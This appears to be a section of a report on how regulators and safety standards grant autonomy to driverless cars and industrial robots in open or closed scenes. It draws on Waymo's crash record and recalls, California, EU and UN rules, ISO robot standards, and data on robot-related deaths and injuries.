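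Ryan and McDermid fear that testing against the human description will create false confidence. They propose probing the network to find where it works, then designing safeguards for the gaps, although they are unsure how feasible this is. The street art example is a failure of recognition that would occur even if the list of entities were complete. Their argument therefore counts against relying on any written description of a scene, even one that measured openness perfectly.

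### Permits in California and Europe

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its cars commercially. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the two stages must total at least 100,000 miles for light vehicles and a million for heavy ones. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the company specifies its own operational design domain (ODD) and certifies that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. The application must still explain what a car will do if it ends up outside its ODD. The company must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles are safe enough.

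A company needs fresh approval for seven kinds of change:

- a different SAE level
- a new type of road
- an increase of more than 15 mph in maximum speed
- a new geographical area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For most light vehicles, such a change also requires 25,000 more test miles. None of the seven involves a new type of entity on streets the company already serves. If a new kind of electric vehicle became common on those streets, the company would have to update its software as necessary for safety but would not need to apply again. The permit also has no expiry date, but the DMV can restrict the permitted area, road types, weather or hours if it finds a problem.

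The mileage requirement is a modest test of openness. A company that drives 50,000 miles without meeting a particular hazard can be 95% confident only that the hazard turns up less than once in about 17,000 miles. Heavy lorries must drive ten times as many miles, although California confines them to specified routes and largely keeps them off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, which probably makes their scenes less open than a robotaxi's. The higher requirement makes more sense as a response to the damage a lorry can do.

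Officials can also change a domain during an emergency by sending an electronic message that marks an area to avoid. The company must then direct its light driverless vehicles to leave or stay away within two minutes. This is a good way to handle an event that nobody listed, because the car doesn't have to recognise it, but somebody must notice the event and send the message. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) acknowledges that the police may also send a driverless lorry on a detour outside its ODD, and suggests that the lorry may then have to move to a minimal risk condition.

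In the European Union, national authorities approve types of vehicle under the European Commission's common rules, and member states keep the right to regulate the vehicles' use on the road. The 2022 regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or as automated valets in predefined parking facilities. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD), and the car must recognise conditions such as rain, darkness, fog, lane markings and the category of road. A separate, explicitly non-exhaustive list covers objects and events to which the car should respond, including wheelchair users, lost cargo and police officers. The regulation thus leaves the scene open and requires the car to handle what it contains, up to all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios. That standard surely covers a fallen ladder, but the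 entities that make a scene open are often ones that nobody foresaw.

In March 2026 the Commission removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking these authorities could approve, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). A parking facility is probably the most closed of the three settings. It is also the slowest, and the draft text for the change, as reproduced by Europalov, mentions "very low speed". Since low speed could also explain the decision, the change is poor evidence that European regulators loosen limits because a scene is closed.

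### The new global rules

A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries voted on identical requirements under two agreements. Rules under the 1958 agreement, whose members include Japan and EU countries, bind the countries that apply them, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Rules under the 1998 agreement, which covers the United States, China and Canada, are templates that each country may choose to adopt.

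The binding UN regulation was still pending in December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May, so companies there have faced rules that vary by state. Lawyers at the firm Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

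Under the draft described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must state its operational design domain (ODD), including geographical limits, roads, weather, lighting and key dynamic elements such as other road users. It must then make a safety case that the remaining risk is reasonable. The draft sets no numerical performance standard, so much depends on how well the authorities examine each case.

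The negotiators also had to consider what counts as a type of entity. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Some other experts questioned whether cars should have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision. The draft already described animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. A single category for animals would be too coarse whichever way the group decided, because a car should treat a dog and a gnat differently.

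### Location, conditions and openness

An operational design domain (ODD) directly limits location, weather, time and speed. It limits openness only as far as somebody controls what can enter the domain. The operator of a locked car park can keep out most things, and a motorway's fences and traffic laws keep out most pedestrians, though not falling cargo. On ordinary city streets, almost anything that physically fits may appear. Shrinking a robotaxi's district from forty square miles to four would make some unusual entities appear less often, but it would still be impossible to list everything that might appear.

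Driving regulation is therefore a precedent for tying autonomy to a place, but not for a strict gate based on openness. Such a gate would forbid robotaxis on the city streets where California allows companies to apply to run them. The regulators rely instead on testing, a safety case and a fallback, so they treat openness more like a trigger for further checks. They could make the trigger more explicit by requiring the frozen-list test during supervised driving in each new district, and every year after that. A company would then need fresh approval if the rate of unlisted types rose, even if its cars still drove on the same streets at the same speed.

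## What driverless cars have met on the road

City streets are open scenes, and robotaxis now carry passengers on them every day with nobody behind the wheel. Their record is the largest test so far of autonomy in an open scene. Waymo's cars, which have driven the most, crash much less often than human drivers. Most of the mistakes that have led to recalls involve things any engineer could have anticipated, such as school buses, traffic cones and police officers.

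### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was providing over half a million trips a week by May 2026 and had data from 170 million driverless miles, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). From these data, the company calculates that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. By November it was also claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

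*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covers the first third of those miles. It compares the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate is based on police crash records and traffic data from the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most and for injuries that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but this figure is much less certain because there were so few of these crashes.

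Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and other researchers might choose a different human benchmark. But the benchmark for pedestrian injuries would have to be about 12 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than human drivers on that measure. A more important limit is that the comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has since had some of its worst difficulties. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can be safer than average and still less safe than a careful person. Deaths are too rare to support strong conclusions. By the rule of three, even 170 million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the American average.

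Even so, the record of driverless cars is much stronger evidence against a strict gate than robots tidying three homes. Nobody could list everything on the streets of San Francisco, yet cars have driven there unsupervised for years and injured fewer people than human drivers would have. One likely reason is that a car can avoid most solid objects without knowing what they are. Crash statistics mainly measure that ability, and they leave out many mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

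### Two crashes that changed the industry

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an employee supervised from the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the software's decisions in its 2019 report.

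The car's radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each change, the software stopped using the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated her either as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It didn't predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited a second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to reduce false alarms. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

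The car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away when it first detected her, more than twice the 48 metres it needed to stop at the normal braking rate in the European rules.

All three kinds of failure contributed. The software's design left out one type of object, pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The changing labels were failures of recognition, and the lost history and one-second delay were failures of handling. People cross roads everywhere, and a careful engineer would have listed pedestrians who do so away from marked crossings, so the omission doesn't show that openness was to blame. A system that kept tracking the object whatever its label would probably have coped despite the omission.

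Human supervision also failed. The employee had been looking at a phone, and the safety board named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about supervisors' tendency to stop paying attention. A strict gate would have required a person in that seat, but Uber already required one, so the gate would not have prevented the death.

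A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 is a better candidate for a true surprise. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. The fallback's designers may well not have considered the possibility of a person under the car. Cruise has since lost its California permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to a paper for the California State Assembly.

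### Waymo's recalls

When a fault affects safety, an American manufacturer has to file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A robotaxi company can often carry out the recall by updating software. A recall covers every vehicle with the faulty system, which for Waymo is usually most of the fleet, even if the fault has appeared in very few of them.

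| Problem | Vehicles | Events reported | Waymo's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, 2025 | 3,067 | 12 police citations | Software update |
| Driving into a flooded road, April 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Avoid roads and weather with a higher flood risk |
| Entering freeway construction zones, April–May 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Restrict freeway driving |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, October–November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | Reduce exposure to closed lanes, then stop freeway driving |
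| Misjudging police directions at junctions, 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus problem to software it released in August 2025 with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. Its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The failure was in handling, since the cars had recognised the bus and had a rule for it, but a second rule overrode the first. A regulator should therefore ask companies to repeat old tests after a major update, even on streets where nothing new has appeared.

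Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025 and knew of no collisions. It counted only the 12 citations it linked to this fault, but the Austin school district listed 19 instances in a letter that month, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district also complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo had installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

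On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The car needed a rule requiring it to stop. Better novelty detection would not have helped, because it had already detected the hazard. The Miami Herald refers to "some vehicles" driving into floods, but the filing describes only this one. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

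According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes the problem to cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Some failures were therefore of recognition and others of handling, but the filing doesn't give enough detail to classify each of the 13 entries.

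In June Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. They returned to Bay Area freeways around the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). Between 1 October and 6 November, cars again drove into closed freeway lanes, eight times in all (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November Waymo made a change intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

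The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo car obeyed the officer at first, but then something briefly blocked its view, according to Claims Journal. This looks like a problem of partial visibility. A person would usually remember that the officer was there and wait.

Novelty might explain one incident that month, in which a Waymo car tried to pass a police "traffic break" on a Bay Area freeway, where a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls being confused by one after moving to California but slowing down anyway. Waymo may never have trained or tested its software on traffic breaks, although it hasn't said so publicly. But they are a regular practice in California, and Waymo would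 have learned of them by spending a few hours with the highway police.

Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and the recalls support this. A car can pass a bus's stop arm, a row of cones or an officer's raised hand without touching anything, so it has to understand what they mean. Flood water is an exception, since it is a physical danger that doesn't look like an obstacle. A car's skill at avoiding unfamiliar objects is therefore weak evidence that it will respond properly to unfamiliar instructions, and a test for a new district should cover both.

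### California's freeway order

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that repeated incursions into active construction zones, with workers present, posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited the three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and the car that had tried to pass the traffic break. (Potter dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, but the recall notice's date of 9 November fits KQED's account better.) The department also noted that Waymo had already gone through restrictions and corrections after the May incidents.

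Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in every market that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its robotaxis still served ordinary streets, and it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company told reporters that it was working with the department to resume freeway service and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

Entries into construction zones were rare overall. At half a million trips a week, 11 in 40 days come to about one in 260,000 trips, though the rate for freeway trips must be higher. But seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, and three did so on one day in November. Unlike human drivers, cars running the same software are likely to fail together when they meet the same thing, so one unhandled type of entity can put many cars in a construction zone before anyone intervenes.

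To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable. Rivers reports that the company was still working on its fix for closed lanes as of 30 November.

The order fits poorly with a cap based on scene openness. Freeways exclude most pedestrians, cyclists and animals, so they are probably less open than city streets, yet the state has barred driverless cars from freeways while still allowing them on city streets. Speed and the presence of roadworkers explain this better. A mistake around cones at 65 mph can kill someone before the car has time to correct it, while a car can more often recover from a mistake on a side street.

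### Narrowing the scene until a fix is ready

When Waymo learned that its cars could not handle something, it kept them away from the places or conditions where they were likely to encounter it. On the day of the flood, it used weather controls and altered maps to change the cars' "approved scope of operation." It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall. It also restricted freeway driving in April, May and November.

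This is a sensible use of the operational design domain. Once a hazard is known, engineers can often link it to a road type or weather forecast, and restricting where or when the cars drive takes effect much faster than new software. But something has to go wrong first, and roadworkers may be the ones who discover the gap.

Keeping driverless cars away from a hazard works less well when the hazard can turn up on almost any street. School buses are an intermediate case. Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day, but the remedies in its filing are all software changes. Violations continued. Traffic breaks and hand signals are even harder to avoid, because police can use them anywhere and without notice.

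The freeway cases also show how hard it is to know when to widen the scene again. Waymo dealt with ramp signs and then with construction zones, but its cars were still entering closed lanes in November. Closed lanes should have been like the few recurring surprises on the hypothetical Elm Street, which engineers could deal with once and for all. But handling all the variations of an entity is much harder than listing it.

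Before reopening the freeways to Waymo's cars, a regulator could ask the company to show, for example, that they mishandle fewer than one in 1,000 closures. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require the cars to pass 3,000 closures without a mistake. The closures would have to be varied and separate, since a hundred cars passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one. Waymo could collect most of this evidence safely with specialists behind the wheel.

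### Remote assistance

Robotaxi companies employ people who can help a car from a distance. In Waymo's system, a *remote assistant* sees the view from the car's cameras and answers queries from its software, such as whether a lane is blocked, or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car still steers and brakes itself. This fallback is useful when the car meets something new, because a person can recognise a film set or a fallen tree that wasn't in the software's training.

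Remote assistance works only if the car detects that it needs help, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has nothing to prompt a request. Waymo's filing on construction zones includes, as part of the remedy, making more remote assistance available once a car has entered a freeway construction zone. This may get the car out sooner but does not prevent it from entering.

Time is another constraint. At 65 mph a car travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, so an assistant who needs ten seconds to understand a scene can't guide the car past cones that have just come into view. The car has to slow down first, which is one reason the June update's lower speeds were valuable. On a quiet street it can stop and wait.

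There may also be too few remote assistants when many cars need help at once. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars asked one question a day and each answer took two minutes, about 19 people working eight-hour shifts could answer them all. If a tenth of the cars asked at the same moment, the company would need about 450. Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had anticipated dark lights, and its software could treat them as four-way stops, but its cars sometimes asked for confirmation. With so many lights out at once, requests surged, and by the company's own account this led to delays that added to the congestion.

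Stopping is also a weak fallback when many cars do it together. In April 2026, a system malfunction left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stuck in traffic in Wuhan, according to The Next Web. An operator seeking permission for a large fleet should therefore have to show what happens when hundreds of cars need their fallback at once.

California's 2026 regulations include new standards for remote operations staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Waymo's cars could ask people for advice during their 170 million miles, so that record is weaker evidence of how the same software would perform without human help.

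### Chosen scenes and uncounted surprises

Robotaxi operators choose where and when to drive. Waymo runs driverless cars in 15 metropolitan areas, mostly in the warmer parts of the country, and can withdraw them from a road or keep them parked in bad weather. If people keep driving through a storm while robotaxis stay parked, the robotaxis' crash rate will look better for that reason alone. Kusano and colleagues' adjustment for location helps with this, but it cannot show how the cars would have performed in places and conditions that Waymo avoided. A good record in Phoenix therefore supports using the same cars in a similar city more strongly than in a snowy one.

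The public figures don't measure openness, even on the chosen streets. California's annual report covers test miles and how often safety drivers took over because of technical failures or other concerns, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Companies also report crashes to NHTSA, with 927 reports in 12 months according to the California State Assembly's paper. Neither the takeover count nor the crash count separates objects that nobody had listed from familiar ones that the car misjudged, and neither includes novel objects that the car passed safely.

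Waymo must have records of many strange encounters, and its engineers could run the frozen-list test on them. If the company published how many unlisted types its cars encountered in each city and how often the cars requested help, regulators could see whether new types were becoming rarer. They can't currently tell whether San Francisco is more like Elm Street or Oak Street, even after tens of millions of miles of driving.

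## Industrial robots, fences and zones

Engineers arranged factories to keep surprises out, so that a simple machine could run all day with nobody watching. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic production line as one "designed to admit no surprises", where human supervisors step in on the rare occasions when something unexpected happens. This is the oldest example of granting autonomy because a scene is closed, and the safety standards developed for it come closer to an openness rule than driving law does. But these standards mainly cover one type of entity, people, and the newer ones let robots work beside people by limiting the robots' speed and force.

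### Stopping for anything that enters

A fence keeps people away from a robot, but sometimes somebody has to go in to clear a jam. The fence's gate has an *interlock*, a switch that lets the robot run only while the gate is shut. Where parts or people pass too often for a gate, engineers may use a *light curtain*, a row of light beams between two posts. When something blocks a beam, a safety controller stops the robot.

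None of these devices has to recognise a person. A light curtain responds the same way to a fitter, a runaway trolley and a falling box, so nobody has to list the possible intrusions in advance. Designers also make many faults look like intrusions. If a lamp fails or a wire breaks, the signal disappears just as it would if someone walked through, and the robot stops.

Such equipment can be extremely reliable. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a reference design for an emergency stop from their employer, Siemens. The parts that detect the signal and decide to stop have an estimated 5.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, or about one in 19,000 years of continuous operation. The hypothetical warehouse detector discussed earlier missed one novel entity in 20. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the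 Siemens estimate covers equipment faults and not people who climb the fence or tape down the gate switch. Still, detecting that something has entered is much easier than identifying it.

A light curtain detects someone crossing it, but not someone already inside, so a worker who has walked through may be standing undetected behind the robot. The robot must therefore stay stopped even after the beams clear, until a person confirms that it may restart. That person is in effect certifying that the scene is closed again, which the robot cannot check.

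### The 2025 revision of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot and its second covers the installation around it. The new edition of the second part (ISO, 2025) applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people allowed in are working adults. It doesn't cover household robots or service robots used among the public. Its methods therefore assume that the people present are working adults, though it doesn't ban robots from other places.

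ISO also acknowledges that it can't list every significant hazard, because robot applications vary so much. The firm that installs a robot has to assess the risks of that installation. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the number of tasks this assessment must consider has grown from 10 to 22, and that they now range from commissioning to disposal. A cell may be closed during production but not while a technician is replacing a gripper, so an assessment of production alone would miss some of the most dangerous hours.

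The 2011 edition named several ways for people and robots to share a space but gave few details. A technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added the details in 2016, and the 2025 edition includes most of it. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm gentle enough to work safely beside people can still injure them if it is holding a knife. This matches the earlier conclusion that openness depends on the job as well as the place.

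In a *monitored standstill*, the robot keeps its power but a safety system checks that it does not move. A worker can load a part by hand and leave before the robot resumes. With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot may keep moving while someone is nearby, but it must slow down or stop before they can touch. Under *power and force limiting*, contact may happen, and the designers keep it too weak to injure anyone. (The standard also covers robots that a worker steers by hand.)

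The force limits cover 29 regions of the body. They distinguish clamping, such as trapping a hand against a table, from knocks, such as hitting an arm that is free to move away. ISO kept the values from the 2016 specification, which were based on pain thresholds. They allow 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, on a clamped hand but only 65 on the face. Installers must now measure the forces their robot produces. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise costs even for simple applications, and they think fences or separation monitoring will often remain the better choice for fast work.

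The first part of the standard also divides robots into two classes. According to IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, Class I robots have lower force and speed, and most industrial robots belong to Class II, which has stricter requirements. ANSI, the American standards body, notes that this part includes a test of the maximum force for Class I robots. The classes therefore depend on how much harm a robot could do, not on how many types of thing it might meet.

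### How far away is far enough

A robot that monitors its separation from people often uses a laser scanner with two fields, as in the cells studied in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026). The robot runs at full speed while the outer field is clear, slows steadily as a person comes closer, and stops when they reach the inner field. If the inner field ends 2 metres from the robot and the outer field ends at 4 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 3 metres away.

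The inner boundary has to be far enough out that the robot can stop before a walking person reaches it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the usual formula:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which a person walks at 1.6 m/s and a robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, then brakes at 2.0 m/s² and stops half a second later.

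| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| The robot keeps moving before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| The robot brakes | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
| Margins for reach and measurement errors | | 0.33 m |
| Total | | 1.90 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. Halving the robot's speed reduces the total to 1.21 metres, so people can work closer to a slower robot.

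This formula uses a maximum approach speed instead of a list of entities, so an unlisted one causes no difficulty as long as the scanner detects it and it comes no faster than 1.6 m/s. Someone running at 4 m/s would require a distance of 3.58 metres. In a related standard on where to place light curtains and similar devices, ISO (2010) bases its distances on walking and arm movements and does not consider running, jumping or falling. Trained adults seldom run at a robot but children do, so the calculation depends on the unstated assumption that somebody keeps children out.

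The robot can change too. If worn brakes or a heavier load halved its deceleration, the required distance would rise to 2.95 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a case in which changed operating conditions would put a person 2.0 metres away about 0.86 metres too close. A company should therefore measure stopping performance regularly, just as it should repeat the frozen-list test.

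Stopping too often is expensive, so engineers try to make the protected space no larger than necessary. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes a system that surrounds each part of the robot with an imaginary sphere, which is recalculated ten times a second and grows when the robot speeds up. Production took 11% longer than it would have if the robot had never stopped or slowed for anyone. Many factories would accept that delay if it let them remove a fence.

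### Zones for driverless trucks

Driverless trucks carry goods around factories and warehouses, so they can't stay in one cell. Their standard, ISO 3691-4, classifies their work areas by who may be there. The definitions below come from ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023). The speeds come from TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), which describes the previous edition of the standard, and the other duties come from a summary by Fabrico, a software vendor.

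| Zone | Who may be present | What the truck may do |
|---|---|---|
| Confined | Nobody, because an enclosure keeps people out | Run with reduced protective measures |
| Restricted | Authorised people only | Run under conditions set by a risk assessment |
| Operating | People on the site | Run at its rated speed if it can detect people and has over half a metre of clearance |
| Operating hazard | People who may be exposed to a hazard, for example where trucks transfer loads | Move at up to 0.3 m/s if person detection is off, with floor markings or extra warnings |
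| Public | Anyone, without training | Outside the standard |

The standard comes close to an explicit openness rule. It allows the same truck on the same floor to do more or less depending on who could be there, and it does not cover areas that anyone could enter. The 0.3 m/s limit also shows how low speed can compensate for a failure to detect people. A truck at that speed has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it would have at 1.5 m/s, and people have longer to get out of its way.

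The rule is narrower than scene openness, though, because it only requires the zone to be closed to people. The zone may still contain a burst sack, a leaking pipe or a fallen pallet that nobody has listed. This seems a sensible simplification, since a truck may kill a person it hits but would only make a mess if it hit a burst sack. Regulators of other robots could likewise choose a few types of entity that the robot might seriously harm and ask whether the operator can keep each of them out.

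Even in the operating zone, workers are partly responsible for avoiding collisions. The 2020 edition, quoted in *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), requires a truck to stop before touching a stationary person but does not cover someone who steps into its path. No detector could prevent every collision of this kind, because a truck at walking pace needs roughly a metre to stop and a person can step out half a metre ahead of it. Workers therefore have to be trained to stay clear. Shoppers and toddlers have had no such training, which is a good reason to treat a public place differently from a warehouse even when the two look the same.

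The zones can also waste time. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* points out that trucks slow down in areas where people may be present even when nobody is there. A truck that slowed only after detecting someone would get more done, but its safety would depend entirely on the detector, whereas a zone speed limit still works when the detector misses a person. The best arrangement is probably to set a maximum speed for each zone and have the truck slow further when it detects someone.

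### A closed scene outdoors

Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines show that a closed scene doesn't need walls or a roof. These trucks can weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded, and they have carried iron ore in Western Australia for more than a decade. Dust, heat and heavy rain make the work difficult, but the public has no access and the mining company decides which vehicles may enter the driverless area. Bulldozers, graders and pickup trucks that work there transmit their positions to the system that directs the haul trucks. The haul trucks also have obstacle sensors, but they don't rely on them to detect most of the traffic.

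That arrangement can still fail. In 2014, a driverless truck at a Western Australian mine collided at a junction with a water cart driven by a person. The state's mining regulator found that the water cart's driver had not been fully aware of the truck's intended path. The company was familiar with both vehicles and knew they shared the roads. A closed list of entities doesn't ensure that they will stay out of each other's way, and with vehicles this heavy a single mistake can be fatal.

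### Deaths inside the fence

The best American count of deaths involving robots is Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the federal Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the descriptions to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years. Fixed robots accounted for 34 of them, and in 32 cases the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power.

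The descriptions mention maintenance on the robot in 24 of the 41 cases (59%). Seventeen of these specify the work, and in 12 of those somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The true share may be higher, because many older descriptions are very short. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 cases up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that.

These numbers are uncertain. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports that NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, and Layne notes that nobody has an unambiguous definition of a robot. The count also can't give a death rate, because it doesn't include the hours people spent near robots. Deaths stayed fairly steady while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, which suggests that each robot has become less dangerous. Deaths per robot in use in the United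 States would be a better measure.

The early cases show how a closed scene can open. In 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. In a later case, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again and crushed him. Neither worker was a novel entity, since engineers know that machines jam and that somebody has to fix them, but the robots were still operating as though nobody was there.

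In November 2023, an industrial robot fatally injured a man at a plant in South Gyeongsang province, South Korea, that sorted and packed peppers and other vegetables. The robot lifted boxes of produce onto pallets. The man, who was in his forties and worked for the robot's manufacturer, was checking its sensor when the arm seized him and pressed him against the conveyor belt. Police told the Associated Press that he had approached the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it, and that it was a simple picking machine with no advanced artificial intelligence.

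The robot did not need to distinguish people from boxes as long as only boxes came within reach. Better recognition might have saved him, but cutting the power would have too. Safety rules normally require maintenance workers to do this and to lock the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. If a technician has to watch the robot move to find a fault, it should run slowly, and only while the technician holds down a switch. Both precautions amount to a strict gate, because the robot loses its autonomy as soon as the scene is no longer closed.

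Robots in shared workspaces mostly cause milder injuries, at least in one state's insurance records. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, about three quarters of which involved robotic arms working in a space shared with people. In 85% of all claims, the worker needed only medical care or no more than seven days off. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and more serious claims fell by 61%.

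The injury data do not show that removing fences makes robots safer. Insurance claims include many small injuries that a census of deaths leaves out, and about a fifth of these claims were for overexertion and similar strains, such as hurting one's back while loading parts. Suresh and colleagues also classified robots by the kind of job described in the claim, so their categories don't show whether an arm had force limits. Shared workspaces can cause severe injuries, and a scanner that reliably detects a walking adult may still miss a hand. Suresh and colleagues cite 77 robot accidents with severe injuries in federal reports from 2015 to 2022. The study of those reports, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, recommends guards and collision avoidance that can detect single limbs, and more effort to prevent finger amputations.

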